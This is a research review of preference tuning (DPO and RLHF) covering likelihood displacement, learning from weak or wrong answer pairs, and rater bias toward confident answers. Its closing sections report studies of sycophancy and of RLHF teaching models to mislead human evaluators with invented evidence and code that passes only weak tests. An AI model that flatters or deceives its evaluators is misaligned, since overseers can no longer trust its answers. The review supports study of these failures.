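Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the decline and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. The remaining pairs mostly contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so the filter works largely by removing pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad. The filter could not have helped if the models had never refused.

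Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *DPO-Shift* that displacement also affects answers the model was not trained on. They used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback pairs. In one of these pairs, the chosen and rejected answers are both the single word "Female." Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's implied score by a number slightly below 1. This keeps the chosen answer's probability higher but separates the two answers less well.

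That repair is useful when the chosen answer is right, but it also protects a chosen answer that is wrong. With a multiplier of 0.5 in the third case of the table, an update with the same step size would raise the probability of Canberra to 0.245 instead of 0.274.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes in ordinary preference data. Their explanation starts from the push against the rejected answer alone. A step of size $s$ that lowers $\log \pi_l$ changes the logits by

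$$\Delta z_i = s\,\pi_i \;\; (i \neq l), \qquad \Delta z_l = -s\,(1 - \pi_l)$$

Pushing down one answer raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to its probability, so the leading answer benefits most. Suppose a model gives Sydney 0.75, Melbourne 0.05 and Canberra 0.2. With $s = 1$, pushing down Melbourne changes these to 0.86, 0.01 and 0.13. Most of Sydney's gain comes from Canberra, because Melbourne had so little probability to lose.

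Training a model against a rejected answer can produce the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected answer's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other answer always rises. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when the model is already confident and when the rejected answer was unlikely to begin with.

The one-token DPO update shows no such effect, because the push towards the chosen answer also changes every logit by $-s\,\pi_i$, which cancels the opposite change from the push against the rejected answer. The two changes cancel only when the model predicts both tokens from the same text. After the answers diverge, their later tokens follow different words, and the push against the rejected answer can squeeze probability towards whichever tokens are most likely at that point.

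Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 training prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text, all of which became less likely during DPO. They also measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. Summed over each answer, the average rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from −130 to −90.

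So DPO can raise the probability of the answer a model was already most likely to give, even if no rater approved of it. For example, if that answer is Sydney, training on pairs that reject some unlikely third city may make Sydney even more likely.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers start out more likely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those from the usual procedure 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. On wrong-over-wrong pairs, however, the extra SFT would teach the model both errors before DPO begins.

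Later work mostly refines this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the squeezing to training that keeps pushing too hard against rejected answers that are already easy for the model to dismiss, not to a flaw in preference training as such. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and gives a theoretical argument that penalizing steep curvature during training reduces the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers, with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

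### Spillover to similar answers

Training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. When Kim and colleagues took a single DPO step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers barely changed. An answer outside the pair that was similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset instead, many of the chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to such side effects between pairs.

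Ren and Sutherland's experimental results are consistent with this. Paraphrases of chosen answers lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of rejected answers, although the model had not trained on either set of paraphrases. For the Australia pair, preferring "Sydney" should therefore also favour other wordings of the same error.

Whether the right answer also becomes more likely depends on which responses the model treats as similar. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares nearly all its words with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so training a model to prefer the Sydney answer over "Melbourne" could also make the Canberra answer more likely. But Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all text written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much its meaning varied. With that kind of similarity, training makes a style of writing more likely, and the right answer gains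 only if it is written in that style.

### Rankings that stay wrong

Even training on a pair that contains the right answer may not make the model rank that answer higher. Chen and colleagues trained three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on a common set of human preferences. They checked how often each model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on new pairs was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because the model favored the chosen answer more strongly in pairs it already ranked correctly.

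They also give the exact loss at which a ranking flips. If $c = \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$, the chosen answer draws level when the loss on that pair reaches

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the first Australia model, $c$ is 0.92 for Canberra over Sydney. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.648, which is easy. If the model gave Canberra a probability of one in a million, the loss would have to fall to 0.24. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so $c$ can easily be 50 for two long answers, which requires a loss of 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones.

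Published models showed the same weakness. On one dataset, four preference-tuned models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Length explains part of this, since chosen answers are often longer and longer texts are less probable, but adjusting for length raised the figures only to 53% or 54%. More training on the same pairs is a poor remedy, because as training moved the Pythia model far from its starting point, its rankings kept improving while its answers scored worse with a judge model.

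Chen and colleagues recommended using better reference models and fresh samples from the model being trained. Kim and colleagues later tried a version of the second idea by replacing the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. They then repeated this with the tuned model. After two rounds, its answers won 58.6% of preference comparisons against those of a model trained on the original pairs, though these comparisons did not measure correctness.

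### Better is not the same as correct

Training on pairs in which both answers are wrong can still improve a model, as experiments on weak and wrong answers show, but the DPO loss cannot reflect that the better answer is also bad. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) argues that relative ranking is insufficient for reasoning even when the chosen answer is correct. DPO can lower its loss by making the wrong solution less likely without making the correct one more likely.

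Researchers collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct only the faulty steps. This gave about 4,000 pairs of mostly identical solutions. During DPO, the implied score of the wrong solutions fell sharply, while the score of the corrected ones stopped rising. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests went from 46.8% to 46.9%.

A different loss on the same pairs did much better. For each pair it is

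$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\theta$ is DPO's implied score. The correct solution has to become more likely than it was in the reference model, and the wrong one less likely, each on its own account. Accuracy rose to 51.5%, and to 52.1% with a version that adjusts the threshold between high and low scores during training.

The comparison shows that a model can learn very different amounts from the same correct answers, depending on the loss. It does not prove that DPO cannot improve reasoning. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on Connect 4, an unrelated board game, from 10.9% to 31.8%, and Olmo 3 included a preference stage specifically to improve reasoning.

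The separate loss also needs labels showing which answers are correct, and a preference mark does not supply them. If Sydney were marked only as "chosen", the loss would push it up just as DPO does. If someone labelled both cities wrong, the loss could push both down. In the three-city model, a single step of size 1 against each would raise Canberra's probability from 0.2 to 0.30.

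## Experiments that train on weak or wrong answers

In the three-city model, training on two wrong answers can raise or lower the probability of the right one, depending on which wrong answer was more probable at the start. In experiments on real language models, training on poor answers usually improved the models, although the gains were much larger for mathematics and route-finding than for recalling facts.

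### Wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, began this line of work. They asked whether a model could improve at problems for which nobody has a correct answer to train on, and chose four tasks in which one wrong answer can be measurably better than another:

- In the shortest-path task, the model looks for the shortest route through a network. A wrong route is better if its length is closer to the minimum.
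- Knowledge Crosswords has three blanks to fill with names that fit a set of stated relations. The measure is the share of blanks filled correctly.
- In the biography task, the measure is the share of statements that passages from Wikipedia support.
- The commonsense task is multiple choice, and a separate model rates how plausible each option is.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, threw away the correct ones and paired the rest. They tried several ways of deciding which answer in a pair was less wrong. Picking the longer answer did slightly worse than chance. The best method had GPT-4o grade every answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. It agreed with the measures above on 70.9% of pairs. With Llama 3 8B as the grader, the same method agreed on only 55.8%, and GPT-4o did much worse than usual when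 it graded its own wrong answers.

For each task, Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO eight times, each time on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. The runs differed in where the answers came from and how the pairs were labeled. For three of the tasks, they also trained on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model then answered new questions correctly.

| Task | Before training | Wrong-over-wrong pairs (eight runs) | Right-over-wrong pairs (two runs) |
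|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 17.9% to 30.3% | 15.3%, 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 4.3% to 12.9% | – |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% to 62.7% | 80.5%, 78.7% |
| Commonsense | 66.9% | 66.0% to 69.8% | 69.2%, 71.1% |

Only one of the 32 runs that trained solely on wrong answers lowered accuracy, and the average gain was 4.5 percentage points. In one example, the shortest route has length 4. The original model found a route of length 6. After training, it found a route of length 5 in one case and the correct route in another.

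The best results in each row are somewhat uncertain because each test set had only about 62 questions, or 38 for commonsense. The same method produced the best run on shortest paths and biographies and the worst run on Knowledge Crosswords. A developer without correct answers could not have known which method to pick for each task.

Right answers were far more useful on Knowledge Crosswords. On shortest paths, however, the best wrong-only run beat both right-over-wrong runs, possibly because right-over-wrong pairs can come only from questions that some model has answered correctly, which excludes the hardest ones.

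More accurate labels did not reliably help. In two of the eight runs per task, the labels came directly from the measures of wrongness, so they were as accurate as the experiment allowed. Those runs gained 4.1 and 4.9 points on average, while the runs that used GPT-4o's most widely separated grades gained 6.0 and 7.0. Yao and colleagues found no significant relation between label accuracy and the gain in correct answers across the four tasks, but they found a clear one for biographies. A large difference between the two answers may matter more than labeling every pair correctly.

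### Calibration after training on wrong answers

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, using the probability a model gave its answer as its confidence. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged each group's gap between confidence and accuracy. This calibration error fell by 4.4 percentage points on average, but it rose in nine of the 32 runs. On Knowledge Crosswords it started at 23.5% and ended anywhere from 9.6% to 31.5%.

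On shortest paths, the calibration error fell in every run, from 64.9% to between 47.4% and 59.6%. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, because when an overconfident model gets more answers right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrows even if its confidence stays the same. In the most accurate run, accuracy rose by 16.1 points and the calibration error fell by 12.7, so the model probably did not become more cautious. In another run, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and the error fell by 15.6, which suggests lower confidence.

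An equal mixture of wrong-over-wrong and right-over-wrong pairs improved calibration the most, by an average of 10.7 points. The researchers suspect that ordinary preference data harms calibration partly because it teaches a model to separate right answers from wrong ones without teaching it how wrong an answer is.

### Weak answers over weaker ones

A weak model's answers can still be mostly correct. Geng and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with bold headings, used such answers to improve a model's general ability. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already produces.

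In one experiment, researchers used about 265,000 prompts to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference tuning. Qwen 2.5 3B, a much smaller model, wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared the answers. After DPO, the 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and grades from GPT-4o, had raised the average to 63.0.

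Preference tuning on weak answers can improve a model even when imitating them makes it worse. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues took pairs written by models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. SFT on the chosen answers lowered that model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. They also trained the model to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's, so the chosen answers could not be better than its own. This raised its average to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

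The gains from the Qwen pairs varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 8B model before | 8B model after | Qwen 3B (chosen) | Qwen 1.5B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 17.8 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 63.1 | 41.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 76.0 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 66.2 |
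| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 15.4 |

The 3B model matches the 8B model on average but is twice as good at MATH, so the gain on MATH is not an example of learning from weak answers. GSM8K provides a better example. The 8B model's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8 when the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, which scored only 66.2, and the rejected ones came from a 0.5B model.

Factual recall hardly improved. The gain on PopQA was 2.1 points, compared with 11.4 on MATH. When the researchers repeated the recipe with OLMo 2 7B, the MATH score rose from 25.3 to 30.0 and the PopQA score stayed at 23.6. The recipe did no better on PopQA when the answers came from two models with a larger gap in factual recall. The two Qwen models' PopQA scores differ by only 0.3 points, which offers little difference to learn from, whereas Llama 3.2 3B outscores its 1B version by 5.5 points. Pairs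 from the two Llama models raised the 8B model's PopQA score by 0.7 points.

Preference pairs built from two models' answers can also make a model worse if the preferred model is the weaker one in some respect. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B version. After training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers, the 8B model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably account for part of the drop.

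### Strong pairs that did harm

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference should be by trying all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The 8B model's results improved as the gap between the paired models' average grades widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Training on two of the pairings made the 8B model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that likelihood displacement may be especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. They did not test this explanation.

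Ettinger and colleagues used the same construction for Olmo 3, but with chosen answers from a strong model, so their results do not show that weak chosen answers are enough.

### A student and two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in logistic regression, a much simpler setting than a language model. A student and two teachers answer yes-or-no questions. Each question is a long list of numbers, and each model decides by multiplying those numbers by its own weights and adding them up. Training makes the student prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's. The student may be more accurate than both teachers.

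On average, each update moves the student's weights along the difference between the teachers' weights. The better teacher's weights lie closer to the correct direction, so this difference points partly in the correct direction, even when both teachers are poor. The rest comes from the teachers' mistakes. With enough dimensions, unrelated mistakes are almost at right angles, so the teachers' mistakes rarely reinforce the student's.

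Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student, but the improvement can be tiny. If the three models' mistakes are completely unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then declines with further training towards 57%, below either teacher's.

The guarantee fails if the better teacher makes too many of the same mistakes as the student. We can measure the overlap between two models' mistakes on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in direction). In the same example, if the worse teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's, training is harmful when the overlap between the better teacher and the student is above 0.25. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may well overlap that much.

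The theorem does not cover wrong-over-wrong pairs. When only "yes" and "no" are possible, two teachers that are both wrong give the same answer, and the update for that question is zero. The student learns only from questions on which the teachers disagree, where one of them must be right. If the teachers' mistakes are independent, only the better one is right on 28% of questions, and only the worse one on 18%. The labels on these questions are therefore right more often than wrong, and the student can apply what it learns to other questions because one set of weights answers them all. Unrelated facts share no common rule, so learning the capital of Brazil does not help anyone work out the capital of Australia.

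### All four combinations of right and wrong

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) tested directly how much it matters whether the answers are correct. They had a 4B Nemotron model attempt mathematics problems, and selected 3,500 for which they could build pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained an 8B Nemotron model on each combination with DPO.

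On mathematics, the subject of the training data, the 8B model scored about 71.1% before this training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its score the most, to 73.0%. Training on wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it the least, to 71.9%.

The order was different on tests of science and other subjects outside the training data:

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Accuracy on science and other subjects |
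|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Here the two sets with incorrect rejected solutions did best. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid faulty reasoning may transfer to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions. The scores span only 0.63 points, so this is weak evidence.

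Most surprisingly, the model also got better at mathematics when it learned to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. If the gains came only from learning which solutions are right, reversing the labels should have made it worse. Something common to all four runs probably contributed, perhaps the extra practice with mathematical reasoning or the researchers' decision to keep the best-performing version from each run, which tends to inflate every result. The small gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs could have the same cause.

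Lee and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the quality of the reasoning. In another experiment, they had a judge grade solutions from a 32B and a 3B model on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most on any one quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and the coherence of the steps was the most reliable criterion for selecting pairs. However, the 32B model's solutions are also correct far more often, so this experiment does not separate the effect of good reasoning from that of right answers.

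Knowing which answers are right can still help when a model's answers differ in quality. In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about an image and then about a blurry version of it, and trained them to prefer the answers to the clear version. Training a 7B model on one set of questions about tables raised its score on another set from 66.4% to 67.2%. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, the score reached 69.9%. For a 3B model, though, training on the unfiltered pairs gave a slightly higher score on the same test, 52.2% against 51.4%.

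### How good the chosen answer must be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict delta learning. They found that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result, while the size of the gap matters much less. They used the same 8B Tülu model as Geng and colleagues. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained on different combinations. These are some of their results with prompts from UltraFeedback:

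| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen answers raised the chat score by more than ten points, while varying the rejected answer paired with the best chosen one changed the score by about three. In a further test, Pan and colleagues widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers by changing only the rejected ones, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

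These findings conflict less than they seem to. Even training the model to prefer the second-worst answers to the worst doubled the chat score, as delta learning predicts. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen answers should not be much worse than the model's own, but that quality beyond that level added little to their average across 11 benchmarks, most of which test abilities with checkable answers. Pan and colleagues base their main comparison on chat quality, which is close to what their reward model measures. In their table, the quality of the chosen answers made much less difference to GSM8K scores.

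The experiments by Lee and colleagues cannot show which of the two views is right. Results outside mathematics improved when they used stronger and stronger models to write the chosen answers and kept a 3B model for the rejected ones. But this change both raised the quality of the chosen answers and widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

Pan and colleagues support their view with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. It amounts to the familiar optimum with the score that Pukdee and colleagues give for chosen and rejected answers from independent sources, whose probabilities are here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

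$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model supplies the rejected answers and $\beta = 1$, the tuned model reproduces the source of the chosen answers. They argue from this that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen answers.

But with a smaller $\beta$, the same formula allows the tuned model to be more accurate than the sources of its training answers. Suppose the Australia model, which says Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, supplies the rejected answers, and a slightly better source, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, supplies the chosen ones. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model says Canberra 30% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 97% of the time, although the better source is usually wrong. Training rarely reaches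 this optimum, but the example shows how a small difference between two poor sources can produce a good model.

The example depends on Canberra appearing in some of the pairs, and more often as the chosen answer than as the rejected one. If a developer removes every correct answer, as Yao and colleagues did, both probabilities for Canberra are zero and the formula is undefined. Pan and colleagues also prove, in an idealized model, that DPO does not change the probability of a good answer that is absent from the comparisons. In a real model that probability can still change, but no pair directly raises it.

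### What the explanations predict for an isolated fact

None of these studies trained a model on pairs of wrong answers to unrelated factual questions, such as the capitals of different countries, and then asked it those questions again. We can still compare what the likely explanations for the gains predict for the Australia model after it is trained to prefer "Sydney" over "Melbourne".

One explanation is that wrong answers can be partly right. A biography with one false date may contain twenty true statements, and a crossword with one wrong name has two correct ones. The average gains in the study by Yao and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. They were 8.3 points for shortest paths, 5.3 for biographies and 3.2 for Knowledge Crosswords, but only 1.4 for the commonsense questions, whose options are the closest to isolated facts. Those questions also left less room for improvement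 than paths or biographies, so their smaller gain may have another cause. If the explanation is right, training would not improve the answer for Australia's capital, since neither city is partly Canberra. It could improve a date, as with the Suez Canal, if the judge prefers the closer one.

Better reasoning habits would explain why models improve so much more at mathematics than at recall. Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the larger model worked through a problem and the smaller one gave only an answer. A model that learns to show its work can solve new problems, even if the solutions it learned from contained mistakes. But the habit could help a model name Australia's capital only if the model has already stored "Canberra" and writing down related facts helps the model retrieve it.

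Preference tuning may also directly improve access to stored knowledge. The PopQA result offers some support, because the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers had stored far fewer of these facts than the 8B model. Its answers are unlikely to have added many new facts to the 8B model, so the 2.1-point gain more plausibly came from facts already stored. However, OLMo 2 gained nothing. If access is the explanation, training on many varied pairs might make the Australia model slightly more likely to answer "Canberra", provided it has stored the fact. The Sydney pair itself would not help, and could strengthen the wrong answer.

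The judge may also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Yao and colleagues took all their training labels from GPT-4o or from measures based on correct answers, so the model had outside help even though it trained on wrong answers only. Whether Llama 3 8B could have improved from its own, much less accurate, judgments remains untested. Delta learning does not need a judge if the two models that write the answers differ enough. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, the final average was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. For an isolated fact, the judge's knowledge helps only if the correct answer, such as "Canberra", is one of the two.

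## Why confident wrong answers win comparisons

When one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong, the comparison rewards the right one only if the rater picks it. Suppose the Australia model produces "The capital of Australia is Sydney, the country's largest city and financial center." and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." A rater who knows the capital will probably choose the second answer, but one who doesn't can still judge which answer is more fluent, detailed and assured, and which matches what they already believed. The Sydney answer may well win on all of these.

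### The rater's score

We can describe this choice by splitting the Bradley-Terry score of an answer into two parts:

$$r = a\,t + b\,c$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $c$ is how confident the answer sounds, from 0 to 1. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much truth and apparent confidence matter to the rater's choice. If a confident error leads a hedged truth by $\Delta c$ in apparent confidence, it wins with probability

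$$\sigma(b\,\Delta c - a)$$

The error therefore wins more than half the time when $b\,\Delta c > a$.

If $a = 3$, $b = 2$, and the Sydney answer leads by 0.8 in apparent confidence, it still trails by 1.4 points overall and wins only 20% of the time. With these weights, no difference in confidence could make the wrong answer more likely to win, because $\Delta c$ cannot exceed 1.

But a rater can reward truth only by recognizing it. For a rater who has no idea what the capital is, $a$ is effectively 0, and the Sydney answer wins 83% of the time. If a share $q$ of raters know the answer, the error wins with probability

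$$q\,\sigma(b\,\Delta c - a) + (1 - q)\,\sigma(b\,\Delta c)$$

| Raters who know the capital | Comparisons that Sydney wins |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 52% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% |

In this example, every rater would give truth more weight than tone if they could tell which answer was correct, but the hedged, correct answer wins only if most of them can.

If both answers sounded equally sure, the uninformed raters would split evenly, and even a few informed raters would be enough for the correct answer, Canberra, to win. Collecting more comparisons would then help, because the uninformed choices would cancel out. It does not help when uninformed raters share a preference for confident answers, because that preference pushes them all towards the same answer.

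When both answers in a pair are wrong, $t$ is 0 for each, so truth doesn't affect the comparison and the more confident answer tends to win. An informed rater might prefer the hedged answer because it is less misleading, but the formula doesn't capture this, since it gives confidence the same weight whether or not the rater has noticed a mistake.

### Errors that sound certain

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects the errors that people notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused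 the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers contained factual errors twice as often as the uncertain ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in the authoritative ones less than a third as often. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not entirely free of bias, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

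The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they seem to have typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers. They earned 60 pence per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour.

Separate groups rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises the quality score, because better answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. That experiment also included answers shown with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the prompt doesn't affect whether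 a statement is true. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar must track the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about the impression made. DeVilling argues that RLHF builds the same indifference to truth into a model by rewarding it for seeming reliable. Complete indifference would mean $a = 0$ in the rater's score. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did penalize factual errors a little, so DeVilling's description is too strong for real preference data.

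A well-calibrated model can still use misleading language. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader can't tell that each one is uncertain. Raters see the wording and not the model's probabilities, so their choices can teach it to sound certain without making it more certain internally.

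### Answers that agree

Raters may also favor answers that agree with them, or with the user who asked the question. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval this way at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human preferences encourage this behavior. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used these comparisons to fit a logistic regression that predicted which answer people had chosen.

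The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues then compared sycophantic replies with truthful ones on 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The sycophantic reply was the one that a reward model scored as most convincing out of 4,096 attempts. There were two truthful replies, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained the mistake.

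The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. A true answer did much better when it was as detailed as the false one.

Human raters compared only the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections, with five raters for each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. A well-written argument for a false claim could therefore win even without flattering the rater.

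Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that agreement is often the right response. A user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia should get a yes. For three collections of human choices between answers, they had a model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether that agreement was warranted. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last column does the same for unwarranted agreement alone.

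| Dataset | Who chose | Any agreement | Unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

These effects are small, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users in Chatbot Arena made false claims about moral or personal matters, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters favored the less agreeable answer to the same kind of claim by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as their raters, so the reason for this contrast is unclear.

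Rewarding agreement can cause trouble even when the agreement is warranted. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement are mostly rewarding truth, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may still learn the broader rule that agreement is rewarded. Their measurements depend on a grading model, which matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases. Two other models agreed with it only moderately about which answers in the datasets contained unwarranted agreement. With any of the three as the grader, though, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in every dataset.

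### Three minutes with a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. Unlike the studies above, theirs compared how well people judged the same model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

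The researchers trained with three different rewards. This table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on human judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
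| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models barely became more accurate. On the reading task, the models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

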